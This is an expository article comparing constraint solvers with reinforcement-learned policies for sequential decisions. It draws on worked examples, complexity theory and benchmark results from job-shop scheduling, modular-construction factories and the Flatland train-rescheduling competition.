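# Constraint solvers and learned policies compared on data, scale and safety

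## How solvers and learned policies choose actions

Many computer programs have to choose one action after another, such as which job a factory machine takes next, which train waits at a junction, or how a drone steers through a gate. Engineers build such programs in two main ways. One is to describe the situation explicitly, including the conditions that any acceptable choice must meet, and have a general search program, called a solver, find a choice that meets them. The other is to train a program, usually in a simulator, until it learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Solvers belong to symbolic AI, in which people write down the knowledge the program uses. Policies mostly come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

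*Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) makes the usual comparison. Reinforcement learning (RL) can handle large numbers of situations and actions with limited feedback, but it needs a lot of training data and does not guarantee safe behaviour. Constraint solvers and hand-written expert systems need no training and "always avoid unsafe behaviors as defined by the model", but modelling the environment and solving the model for every decision is often too complex to be feasible.

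A solver whose model omits a glass door will plan a route through it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) contrast symbolic methods, which offer proofs but scale less well, with RL, which scales but offers no proofs. They stress that a proof of safety holds only relative to the model behind it.

Spieker asserts differences between solvers and learned policies but does not measure them. The paper's two experiments, on a card game and a grid puzzle, compare a learner with and without added constraints, and neither includes a solver playing alone. The claims are still plausible, and most of them follow from how the two kinds of program work.

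### Constraint models and the search for a solution

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables x₁, …, xₙ, a finite domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints that each restrict some of the variables. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain without violating any constraint. In the optimisation version, the goal is to find the solution that minimises an objective function, which is a number computed from the variables.

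For example, three lorries, A, B and C, share a loading dock that is open in hours 1 to 4. Each needs the dock for an hour, and its letter also stands for the hour it loads. Only one lorry fits at a time, so A ≠ B, A ≠ C and B ≠ C. Lorries B and C carry fresh food and must load by hour 2, so B ≤ 2 and C ≤ 2. Without these constraints, there are 4³ = 64 possible combinations of hours.

A solver starts with propagation, which deletes from each domain the values that some constraint already rules out. The deadlines cut B and C down to {1, 2}, while A keeps {1, 2, 3, 4}. Checking the lorries in pairs removes nothing more, because whichever hour one lorry takes, each of the others still has a different hour left. So the solver has to guess. It sets A = 1 and propagates again, which removes hour 1 from the domains of B and C. Both lorries then have only hour 2 left, which violates B ≠ C. The solver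 backtracks, meaning it undoes the guess, removes hour 1 from A's domain and tries A = 2. This fails in the same way, because B and C both have only hour 1 left. The solver then guesses A = 3, which leaves hours 1 and 2 for B and C. Its fourth guess, B = 1, forces C = 2 and completes the schedule.

Suppose the depot manager wants the last lorry to leave as early as possible. The objective is then the largest of the three hours, and the schedule just found scores 3. To find a better one, the solver adds the constraint that the objective must be below 3. That leaves only hours 1 and 2 for A, and both have already failed. The solver has therefore proved that the schedule is optimal after checking only a small part of the 64 combinations. If A had also carried fresh food, the same two failures would have proved that no schedule exists. A learned policy cannot prove this and would propose a schedule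 anyway.

How people write the model affects how long the search takes. A modeller can replace the three pairwise conditions with a single one, "all different", for which solvers have a stronger propagation rule. If the other two lorries can use only hours 1 and 2, they will take both, so the solver removes those hours from A's domain before it guesses. This eliminates the dead ends without changing the solutions. The difference is negligible with three lorries, but with three hundred it can determine whether the solver finishes in a second or never. Spieker mentions a related choice between dedicated modelling tools, such as MiniZinc, and checks written directly in the application's own code. The tools come with solvers whose answers are correct if the model is, but they add software to the system. Writing the checks directly avoids this but makes mistakes more likely.

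An expert system also decides from explicit knowledge, in the form of if–then rules written by domain experts, such as "if the battery is below 20 per cent and the charger is free, drive to the charger". An inference engine compares the rules' conditions with the known facts, applies the rules that match, and adds their conclusions to the facts, so one rule can trigger another. If matching rules recommend different actions, the system follows a fixed order of priority. It does not need to search through combinations of values, so each decision takes little computation, and a reader can trace which rules led to an action. But the rules cover only the situations their writers thought of. An expert system by itself also gives a weaker guarantee than a constraint solver, because it does not test the chosen action against a list of conditions that must always hold unless somebody adds a separate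 check.

### Learning a policy from reward

RL instead describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that determines the next state from the current state and action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each action in each state. Spieker writes T as a function with a single outcome. Könighofer and colleagues use a more general form, in which T gives a probability for every possible next state and can therefore account for wind, faulty sensors and other people's behaviour. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

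The learner, or agent, tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step contributes 0.81. With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps keeps about 37 per cent of its value. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in each state, and the program either samples from these probabilities or takes the most probable action.

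In this framework, a collision usually incurs a large negative reward instead of being ruled out by a constraint. If a short cut across a cart track gains a robot 1 point but leads to a collision one time in twenty, with a penalty of 10 points, the expected loss is 0.5 and the best possible policy takes the short cut. More training would only make the robot take it more reliably. Raising the penalty to 100 makes the policy avoid the track, but the short cut becomes worthwhile again if the probability of a collision is low enough. A constraint can't be traded against reward. This is part of its appeal, but it also means that an overly strict constraint can leave a program with no permitted action.

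Several families of algorithm learn policies. Spieker uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that should raise the expected return. Spieker's set-up has two networks that share their early layers. The actor takes the state and outputs a score for each action. The critic takes the same state and outputs one number, the return it predicts from that state.

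Training alternates between playing and updating. The agent plays with its current policy, often in dozens of copies of the environment at once, and records its actions and the rewards that followed. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which in the simplest case is the observed return minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the actor gave an action a probability of 0.25, the critic predicted a return of 5, and the return was 8. The advantage is +3, so the update makes that action more probable in that state. A negative advantage would have made it less probable. PPO also removes the incentive for large changes, because the recorded games come from the old policy and become unreliable for updating a very different one. At the usual setting, raising the action's probability by more than a fifth, here beyond 0.30, doesn't improve the training objective any further.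 The algorithm also moves the critic's predictions towards the observed returns. After a few passes over the records, it discards them and the agent plays again.

This training takes a lot of data because every update needs fresh play, and a return is a single number that sums up a long run of actions, many of them irrelevant to the outcome. Only repetition separates the good moves from the lucky ones. Spieker points out that the trained network selects an action in every state, including states unlike any in its training, and an ordinary policy network gives no warning when that happens.

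### What scale does to a solver, and safety to a learner

A warehouse floor can be modelled as a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with one robot and k carts that move on their own. Each of the k + 1 vehicles can be in any of 100 cells, so the warehouse has 100^(k+1) states, including those in which vehicles collide. With the floor size unchanged, one cart gives 10⁴ states, five give 10¹² and ten give 10²². A program that processes a million states a second would take a hundredth of a second for one cart, eleven and a half days for five and about 300 million years for ten.

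A shield is a component that blocks every action after which harm could no longer be avoided. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states. An environment with three carts has 10⁸ states, which is well within that limit, but one with five carts exceeds it. Modellers can handle larger environments by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature in the building or the robot's destination.

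A constraint solver does not have to enumerate every state of the warehouse, because it plans from the current one. Planning the next twenty steps for six vehicles takes only 120 variables, but each variable has up to 100 values, so the combinations multiply just as the states do. The solver must also search again when a cart turns unexpectedly. Whether it finishes in time depends on how many values propagation can eliminate, which nobody can predict from the size of the problem.

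Adding vehicles slows a policy network less than it slows a solver. The network's input for six vehicles is twelve coordinates, each further vehicle adds two more, and the time to compute an action barely changes. However, the network has to generalise from few examples, since a training run of 100 million steps visits at most one in ten thousand of the 10¹² states. For the rest, engineers rely on the network to respond sensibly to states that resemble ones it has seen. It often does, but it is unclear how anyone could verify this.

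One way to bound a policy's failure rate is to test it. If a policy fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough trials, all successful, to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p.

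| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

At one minute each, three million trials take nearly six years, or three weeks on a hundred simulators running in parallel. These trials are in addition to training, and they apply to one fixed policy, so they must be repeated if the network is retrained. A single failure raises the number of trials required from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, because runs in a simulator without glass doors don't test how the policy handles them.

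A solver replaces these trials with a proof that covers every case within the model, including one-in-a-billion cases. The proof applies to the real warehouse only if the model is right, and checking that takes data. Showing that the warehouse departs from the model in fewer than one run in a million requires watching about three million runs, as many as testing the policy requires.

### What complexity theory allows

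Because the number of combinations grows, it matters whether a cleverer method could avoid the search. Constraint satisfaction is NP-complete, which means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast algorithm for finding solutions would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, noted that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in early October 2026 did not include an answer to it.

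Until that month most theorists also worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the constraint problem in which every variable is true or false and every constraint is a clause of at most three parts, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn). Roughly, each additional variable would multiply the worst-case effort by at least some fixed factor greater than 1.

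The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation found by an AI model, and both refutations are algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that these algorithms count all the solutions of a formula with n variables in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute the hypothesis. If we ignore the hidden constant and use natural logarithms, the exponent is about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.63n for a trillion.

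Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle small enough to check by hand. Three switches must satisfy two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight settings do. Because both rules involve switch 2, a program cannot split the puzzle into independent parts, count the solutions to each and multiply. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then becomes a function of T, in this case the straight line 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the line's slope, −2, give the count at T = 0, which is the original puzzle's answer, 5. On large formulas the curve has a high degree, the parts never separate completely,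 and the slopes take a lot of computation. The method's achievement is to keep the computation required by all of these below 2ⁿ at once.

The refutation changes nothing for practical solvers at present. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof of OpenAI's sharpest bound. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time it guarantees beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, and a formula that large could never be written down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates when Anthropic's method overtakes the best algorithms already known. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original method became faster at about 2^33858 clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lowered that to about 2^420.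 Such a formula with a million variables has about 2^20 clauses. Majdoddin also proved that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, so tuning will not make the approach practical. Both original papers state that their algorithms are not meant for use.

Even the theory of which problems are hard has changed less than the headlines suggested. Brunner and colleagues use an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for 3-SAT for every constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it. They show that many of the known lower bounds still hold under this assumption, with a very slightly smaller exponent. They also prove that if any NP-complete type of true-or-false constraint problem can be solved that fast, all of them can. In The Standard's *Shock,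 vindication, regret* (2026), an AFP interview, Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the refuted hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result", though one that opens the way to more efficient computing. Impagliazzo expects immediate consequences for almost no one but says later improvements might lead to better tools.

Worst-case theory has never predicted solvers' practical performance well. MIT's *SAT Algorithms* (2020), a set of lecture notes, reports that solvers often handle practical instances very efficiently but still take exponential time on some. Spieker's "often infeasible" describes this kind of practical experience, and support for it did not change in October 2026.

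Complexity theory applies to learned policies too, because training does not make an NP-complete problem easy. A network of moderate size that correctly solved every instance in a fraction of a second would be the kind of fast method that most theorists believe is impossible. We should therefore expect a policy that always answers quickly to give some wrong or poor answers on hard problems, while a solver can take a long time to solve them.

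### Five measures for a comparison

Speed, data and safety trade off against one another, so comparing solvers and learned policies on only one of them can favor either approach. Comparing them on five measures together is fairer.

Human modelling work is everything people have to write before the program can act. A solver needs variables and constraints, and an expert system needs rules. A learner needs a reward function and, nearly always, a simulator, which can take as much work to build as any constraint model. Training data is the number of steps, episodes or recorded decisions that the learner trains on. A solver needs no training data, though people may have to collect data to estimate the travel times or failure rates in its model.

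Computation per decision is the time between receiving a situation and acting on it. It excludes computation done beforehand, though engineers can shift work between the two stages with either method. They can solve a constraint model in advance and store the answers, or add a search to a learned policy when it makes a decision.

If a task has a score, that score measures the quality of the result. For optimisation problems, the usual measure is the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution falls short of the best possible one. If the shortest possible schedule takes 100 hours, a 105-hour schedule has a gap of 5 per cent. When nobody knows the optimum, researchers compare against the best known solution, which can make the gap look smaller than it is.

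The last measure is the guarantee, which may be a proof relative to a model, a statistical bound relative to test conditions, or nothing. It matters exactly what a proof covers. When a solver reaches its time limit, it may have a schedule that satisfies every constraint but no proof that the schedule is good, or it may have no schedule at all when the machine has to act.

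## Factory scheduling by exact solver and by learned dispatcher

Factory scheduling allows an unusually direct comparison, because researchers run solvers and learned policies on the same published instances and score both by schedule length. The standard version is the job-shop problem. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs one particular machine for a known time. A machine handles one operation at a time, without interruption. The task is to choose start times that minimize the makespan, the time at which the last operation finishes.

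*Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and To Van, 2026) works through an example with two jobs and two machines. We will call the machines the lathe and the drill, count time in minutes, and ignore the example's limits on electric power for now. Job A needs the lathe for 89 minutes and then the drill for 35. Job B needs the drill for 30 minutes and then the lathe for 54.

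Either machine can take either job first, which gives four combinations. If the lathe starts with A and the drill with B, the makespan is 143. Two other combinations force the four operations to run one after another and take 208. The last is impossible because the lathe would wait for B, B for the drill, the drill for A, and A for the lathe. With n jobs that each visit all m machines, there are (n!)^m combinations, or about 10^182 for 15 jobs on 15 machines.

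### The constraint model and the proof

The model has one variable per operation, its start time. Let a₁ and a₂ be the start times of job A's two operations, and b₁ and b₂ those of job B's. Precedence conditions keep each job in order:

a₂ ≥ a₁ + 89 and b₂ ≥ b₁ + 30

No-overlap conditions keep each machine to one operation at a time, the lathe first and then the drill:

b₂ ≥ a₁ + 89 or a₁ ≥ b₂ + 54

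a₂ ≥ b₁ + 30 or b₁ ≥ a₂ + 35

The objective is to minimise the larger of a₂ + 35 and b₂ + 54. The two "or" conditions make the problem difficult, because once the order on every machine is fixed, the earliest start times can be found by addition.

Most of the studies below use CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's free OR-Tools package. It treats each "or" as a true-or-false choice and combines propagation and backtracking with several other techniques. After a dead end, it works out which choices caused the conflict and adds a constraint, called a "nogood", that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. It also runs several searches in parallel. Some release part of the best schedule so far and solve that part again, while others try to raise the lower bound, a makespan that no schedule can beat.

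In the example, suppose the solver has found the 143-minute schedule and now looks for one of 142 minutes or less. Job B still needs 54 minutes once it reaches the lathe, so b₂ can be at most 88. Job A needs 124 minutes in all, so a₁ can be at most 18. If A goes first on the lathe, B cannot start there before minute 89. If B goes first, A cannot start before minute 84, because B spends 30 minutes on the drill and 54 on the lathe. Both orders break a limit, so 143 minutes is optimal.

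On large instances, the gap between the best schedule found and the lower bound closes slowly. If it closes completely before the time limit, the solver has proved the schedule optimal. Otherwise, the solver returns the schedule and the bound, and the remaining gap is the most by which the schedule could still be improved.

### A dispatcher that builds the schedule one operation at a time

Many factories instead use dispatching rules, which pick the next operation by a simple priority. A rule that always adds the shortest available operation would schedule B on the drill and then on the lathe, and end at 208. The rule "most work remaining" would start with A and end at 143. The ranking of these rules changes from one factory to another, which is why people train a network to pick the next operation.

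*RESCHED* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned dispatcher. At each step, it considers every operation whose predecessor is already in the schedule. It uses four numbers: when the job is ready, when the machine is free, how long the operation takes, and how long it would take on the fastest machine that can do it. A network scores each possible pairing of operation and machine, and the dispatcher picks the pairing with the highest score. Earlier dispatchers often used more than twenty hand-designed features. Xiao and colleagues reduced the inputs of one earlier dispatcher, DANIEL, from 26 features to 5 without making its schedules longer.

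The network chooses only the next operation, and the program around it starts that operation as soon as both the job and the machine are available. Precedence and no-overlap therefore hold in every schedule the program completes, however poorly the network is trained. The usual contrast between a solver that respects the constraints and a policy that may violate them doesn't apply to the ordinary job shop, but it does apply when a network predicts the whole schedule at once. *Two-Stage Learning For the Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (2023) trains a network to imitate a constraint solver's start times. The network's predictions often break constraints even though training penalises violations, so a separate step has to repair them.

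ReSched learns by reinforcement and needs no solved examples. It uses the time the longest job would take if it never had to queue as a crude lower bound on the makespan, and it loses a point for each minute that a move adds to this bound. In the two-machine example, the bound starts at 124. In the good schedule, it rises once, to 143, when B has to wait for the lathe, and the dispatcher loses 19 points. In the bad schedule, sending B to the lathe first brings no immediate penalty, but the dispatcher loses 84 points on the next move because A can't start until minute 84. Apart from a slight discount, the rewards add up to 124 minus the makespan, so a higher return means a shorter schedule.

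Xiao and colleagues train with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to PPO that compares each return with the average instead of with a critic's prediction. A full run uses one or two million randomly generated instances. A reduced run with 80,000 schedules, on instances with 10 jobs and 5 machines, took about 30 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, two million schedules would take about half a day.

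### An hour of search against one pass of the network

The Taillard instances, published in 1993, are a standard test for job-shop methods. Xiao and colleagues trained ReSched only on random instances with 10 jobs and 10 machines and then ran it once on each Taillard instance. CP-SAT had an hour per instance. The table gives the average optimality gap in per cent, measured against the best known makespan.

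| Jobs × machines | Best dispatching rule | ReSched, one pass | CP-SAT, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 45.0 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| 20 × 15 | 47.7 | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 42.8 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 × 15 | 45.0 | 21.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 × 20 | 48.2 | 22.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 × 15 | 30.1 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 × 20 | 37.9 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 × 20 | 20.2 | 9.6 | 3.9 |

The solver produces the best schedules at every size, including the largest, which has 2,000 operations. The network cuts the best rule's gap by roughly half or more, and it beats two earlier learned dispatchers on six of the eight sizes (seven according to the paper's text, but six by its own figures). These results give no reason to use the network in a factory that can wait an hour for a schedule.

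As job shops get harder, CP-SAT stops proving its schedules optimal before it stops finding good ones. On randomly generated instances, it proved optimality for all of those with 10 jobs and 10 machines and for 99 per cent of those with 15 and 15. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because the share fell to 4 per cent at 20 jobs and 20 machines, rose to 48 per cent at 50 jobs and 20 machines, and fell again to 2 per cent at 100 jobs. The rise is plausibly because, when there are many more jobs than machines, the total work waiting for the busiest machine is itself a tight lower bound, as in the two-machine example, where the lathe has 89 + 54 = 143 minutes of work.

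The ranking changes in the flexible job shop, where several machines can do the same operation and the scheduler has to assign machines as well as sequence operations. On instances with 40 jobs, 10 machines and operation times between 1 and 99, CP-SAT had 30 minutes per instance and did not prove any schedule optimal. ReSched's schedules were 4.6 per cent shorter than CP-SAT's after one pass, and 7.6 per cent shorter when it sampled 100 schedules and kept the best. With the same numbers of jobs and machines but shorter and more uniform operation times, the solver stayed about 1 per cent ahead. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Approach for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin, 2023) had already reported a similar reversal on very large instances of the ordinary job shop, where its learned dispatcher beat a constraint solver that had the same amount of time.

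### Orders that outgrow the solver

Zhang, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *SLAB*, show most clearly where one method begins to outperform the other. They study factories that build room-sized modules for apartment towers in Singapore. A module has to wait 12 to 48 hours after casting, waterproofing and each coat of paint, while the station that worked on it serves other modules. Each module goes through 22 operations, and the factory has 25 stations. The routes come from an official guidebook, but the durations are engineering estimates, so the results are useful for comparing the methods but not for predicting any real factory's hours.

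CP-SAT ran cold, meaning without a starting schedule, and also with a hint, a complete schedule that the solver can adopt and improve. One hint came from the shortest-operation rule and the other from the learned policy. The solver used four processor cores and ran for 300 seconds on each order of up to 30 modules and 600 seconds on each larger order. The table gives the average makespan in hours.

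| Modules | Shortest-operation rule | CP-SAT, cold | CP-SAT, hint from rule | SLAB policy | CP-SAT, hint from policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216.0 | 203.2 | 203.2 | 211.3 | not run |
| 20 | 265.1 | 253.7 | 253.4 | 255.0 | not run |
| 30 | 324.9 | 318.9 | 318.5 | 308.7 | not run |
| 50 | 449.0 | 464.2 | 444.1 | 414.9 | 409.4 |
| 80 | 620.3 | 724.5 | 617.1 | 570.3 | 563.9 |

At 10 modules there is no reason to use the policy. CP-SAT proved 83 of the 100 schedules optimal and matched the policy's makespan within 5 seconds on every order. The policy overtakes the solver between 20 and 30 modules. At 80, the solver did worse than the simple rule when it started without a hint. Given the rule's schedule as a hint, it improved on that schedule by only half a per cent in ten minutes. More computation hardly helped. On a subset of the 80-module orders, the hinted solver reached a makespan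 of 616.0 hours after half an hour, and 615.6 after ten minutes with 16 parallel workers, compared with 568.6 for the policy.

The best schedules came from using the policy and CP-SAT together. CP-SAT started from the policy's schedule and shortened it by a further 0.7 per cent at 50 modules and 0.5 per cent at 80. In *Leveraging Constraint Programming in a Deep Learning Approach* (Echeverria, 2024), a network trained on a solver's optimal schedules only begins the schedule, and a solver completes it.

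Training the SLAB policy took 2.8 GPU-hours, about as long as seventeen of the solver's ten-minute runs. The trained policy then scheduled an order of 10 modules in 0.7 seconds and one of 80 in 13 seconds, on a single processor core. A factory that plans large batches every week would soon save more computing time than the training took, though not necessarily enough to make up for the work of finding a good way to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained on 10-module orders, in which modules spend 15 per cent of their idle time queuing for a station, compared with 73 per cent in 80-module orders. They therefore halved the waits during training so that the small orders would contain more queues. The same network trained with the true waits produced 80-module schedules of 592 hours instead of 570.

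The learner also depended on an accurate model. When three existing networks planned without the waits and a program then shifted their plans to fit them, the schedules were 42 to 133 per cent longer than when the same networks dispatched in a simulator that included the waits.

The solver can outperform the policy again when constraints are tight. If modules wait in a shared storage area, a 50-module order needs up to about 21 places at once. The policy still did better with 16 places, but with 8 its schedules averaged 649 hours, against 593 for CP-SAT after two minutes.

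After a disruption such as a late delivery or an urgent extra module, the better method depends on the size of the order. For 10 modules, CP-SAT found a new plan in under half a second on average and proved at least 97% of its plans optimal. For 50 modules, the learned policy gave the shortest new plan after five of six kinds of disruption. But it changed the old plan in about 560 places, more than twice as many as the solver did, which matters if workers have already prepared for the old plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) considers jobs that keep arriving unannounced, so a proof of optimality covers only the jobs known so far. Its policy chooses among ten combinations of familiar rules at every event and beats each combination used alone. The policy also compares well with solving an exact model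 again at every arrival, especially when jobs and machines differ widely.

*BOLT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), by an overlapping team, adds a few heavy vehicles that carry modules between stations. Without a starting schedule, CP-SAT found no feasible plan within an hour on any of the three 50-module instances tried, so the team gave it the best schedule from nine pairs of rules. At 10 modules, the policy's schedules were then 5 to 15 per cent longer than the solver's, partly because the solver's model allowed vehicles to set off earlier than the policy's did. At 50 modules, the solver was 3 per cent ahead when travel times were moderate, and the policy was 2 per cent ahead when they were long. At 80 modules and three vehicles, the policy's schedules were 4.2 per cent shorter than the solver's after an hour.

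Beating a solver at its time limit is weaker evidence than it sounds. At 80 modules, CP-SAT's schedule and its lower bound were still 34 per cent apart on average after that hour, so the policy had beaten a search that was far from finished. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good schedules, beat BOLT's single-pass schedules at 50 modules when given ten minutes.

### Maximum time lags

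The waits in the module factory are minimum lags, since the concrete must cure for at least a day but may stand for longer. These are easy for a dispatcher to handle, because postponing an operation always satisfies them. A maximum lag instead sets a deadline, as when glue must go into the press within 20 minutes or metal must reach the forge before it cools.

Suppose job B in the two-machine example must start on the lathe within 20 minutes of leaving the drill. The dispatcher puts A on the lathe and B on the drill at minute 0, as in the earlier best schedule. B leaves the drill at minute 30 and must be on the lathe by minute 50, but A occupies the lathe until minute 89. No later move can fix the schedule. The mistake was starting B on the drill at minute 0, though that move violated no constraint when the dispatcher made it.

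The remedy is to leave the drill idle until minute 39. B then finishes drilling at 69 and moves to the lathe at 89, exactly on its deadline, and the makespan is still 143. A dispatcher that starts every operation as early as possible cannot produce this schedule, and the only ones it can complete take 208 minutes. In the ordinary job shop, starting early does no harm because, as Tassel and colleagues explain, a program can shift every operation of a finished schedule to its earliest time without lengthening the makespan. That is no longer true with maximum lags. In CP-SAT, the new rule adds one line to the model, b₂ ≤ b₁ + 50, and the solver can set b₁ to 39.

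The SLAB paper points out that an action mask that removes moves which would miss a deadline does not prevent every missed deadline. A deadline can expire later, while every suitable machine is busy, and by then the mask has no moves left to allow. Training is also harder, because a violation may appear dozens of moves after the one that caused it, and the policy has to learn from the reward which move that was.

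In *On the use of ML and LLM for hard scheduling problems*, Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch (2026) compared a learned scheduler with the CP-SAT solver at Airbus, using project schedules with maximum lags, where even finding a feasible schedule is difficult. They trained a network on CP-SAT's solutions to order tasks, and a repair program then tried to turn each order into a valid schedule. The network did better than well-known ordering rules, but its repaired schedules often failed the final check, and on most instances CP-SAT found a better schedule in less time.

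The experiments also covered projects without such lags, in which each task can run in several modes that use different amounts of limited resources. There the result reversed, and CP-SAT failed to match the network within 30 minutes on 257 instances. But in a further test on 50 large instances, the network answered in under a second with schedules averaging 38 per cent above the best found, while CP-SAT, with a minute per instance, averaged 14 per cent in one configuration and under 1 per cent in another, so the solver's results depend heavily on how it is set up.

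*When does learning stop, and exact search have to take over?* (Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation, August 2026) describes how a University of Wuppertal group combined the two methods for flexible job shops with maximum lags. An extended version of ReSched builds the complete schedule, and a solver then repairs only the operations involved in a violation. During training, the policy loses reward whenever the solver is needed, so it learns to rely on the solver less. It needed repairs up to 20 per cent less often than common dispatching rules did, and 12 per cent less often than a strong search heuristic.

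On large instances unlike those in training, the hybrid produced feasible schedules 96 per cent of the time and the exact solver alone 90 per cent. At least 6 in every 100 instances therefore had a valid schedule that the solver alone missed. An exact solver misses a valid schedule only when it runs out of time, so the 90 per cent reflects a time limit. The announcement does not state that limit, and a longer one might close the gap. The group calls the solver indispensable because the policy still fails to learn the long-range dependencies that maximum lags create. The hybrid's advantage comes from giving the solver a small problem instead of a large one.

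### What a proof adds to a good schedule

A planner with a 143-hour schedule and no lower bound cannot tell whether another day of computing would save ten hours or nothing. A proof of optimality answers that question and shows what would have to change to shorten the schedule. In Nguyen and colleagues' two-machine example, the best makespan with the power limits restored is 187 minutes, because the supply between minutes 89 and 133 is too weak to start job B on the lathe. Rearranging the jobs cannot reduce this time, so only more power or different working hours would help.

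Proofs also expose errors. Nguyen and colleagues solved all 35 published instances of this power-limited job shop to proven optimality, using two kinds of exact solver that agreed on every makespan. Four of the results improved on the best schedules an earlier heuristic had found. Several published makespans were shorter than the proven optimum, so no valid schedule could have achieved them. Comparing one heuristic with another would not have revealed these errors, because the impossible makespans would have looked like the best results.

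A proof of infeasibility is similarly useful because it shows a manager that the factory must relax a deadline or add a machine. A dispatcher's dead end doesn't show this, because the order may be impossible or the dispatcher may have made a poor choice early on.

A lower bound can also limit how far a learned schedule could be from the optimum. BOLT's lower bound is the largest of three quantities: the time the longest job needs, the work per machine, and the loaded travel per vehicle. A program can calculate it before scheduling starts, without a solver. On the large batches in the main comparison with CP-SAT, the bound guarantees only that the policy's schedules are within 38 to 47 per cent of optimal on average.

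## Rescheduling trains in the Flatland competition

A railway resembles a job shop in which trains are the jobs and stretches of track are the machines. The main difference is that a half-finished part can wait beside a machine without getting in the way, while a waiting train occupies track that other trains need. One breakdown can therefore delay many trains on a network like that of the Swiss Federal Railways, which runs more than 10,000 trains a day.

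The company worked with the competition platform AIcrowd to develop Flatland, a simplified railway simulator, partly to find out whether RL could reschedule trains after a breakdown. The 2020 competition offered separate prizes to attract RL entries but scored planners and learned policies on the same maps. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the leading entries.

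### The task and its score

A Flatland map is a grid of cells, some of which contain track. Each cell has room for one train, and a train at a switch has at most two ways to go. In 2020 every train moved at the same speed, one cell per step. Trains wait off the map until they depart and disappear when they arrive. They cannot reverse, so if two trains meet head-on on a single track, they block it permanently. Each train also breaks down at random, at worst about once every 250 steps, and then stands still for 20 to 50 steps.

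In the main round, the number of trains per map grew from one to 6,256, far more than the organisers expected any entry to handle. An entry had ten minutes to plan for each map, ten seconds to choose the moves at each step, and eight hours in total, including the simulator's running time. The evaluation stopped early if fewer than a quarter of the trains arrived in a test of ten maps.

The score for one map with n trains is

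s = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / (n × T_max)

where Tᵢ is the step at which train i arrives and T_max is the time limit. A train that never arrives counts as T_max. The limit is eight times the sum of the map's width, its height and the number of trains per city. The maps for two trains measured 25 by 25 cells and had two cities, so T_max was 8 × (25 + 25 + 1) = 408. If the trains arrive at steps 51 and 102, the score is 1 − 153/816, or 0.81. If the second train gets stuck, the score falls to 1 − 459/816, or 0.44. There is also a bonus of 1/T_max for bringing every train home, which is too small to matter much.

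An entry's total score is the sum of its scores on all the maps it gets through in eight hours. Each map is worth at most one point, so spending more time on one plan is worthwhile only if it adds more points than spending that time on later maps would.

### A planner that gave up on the best plan

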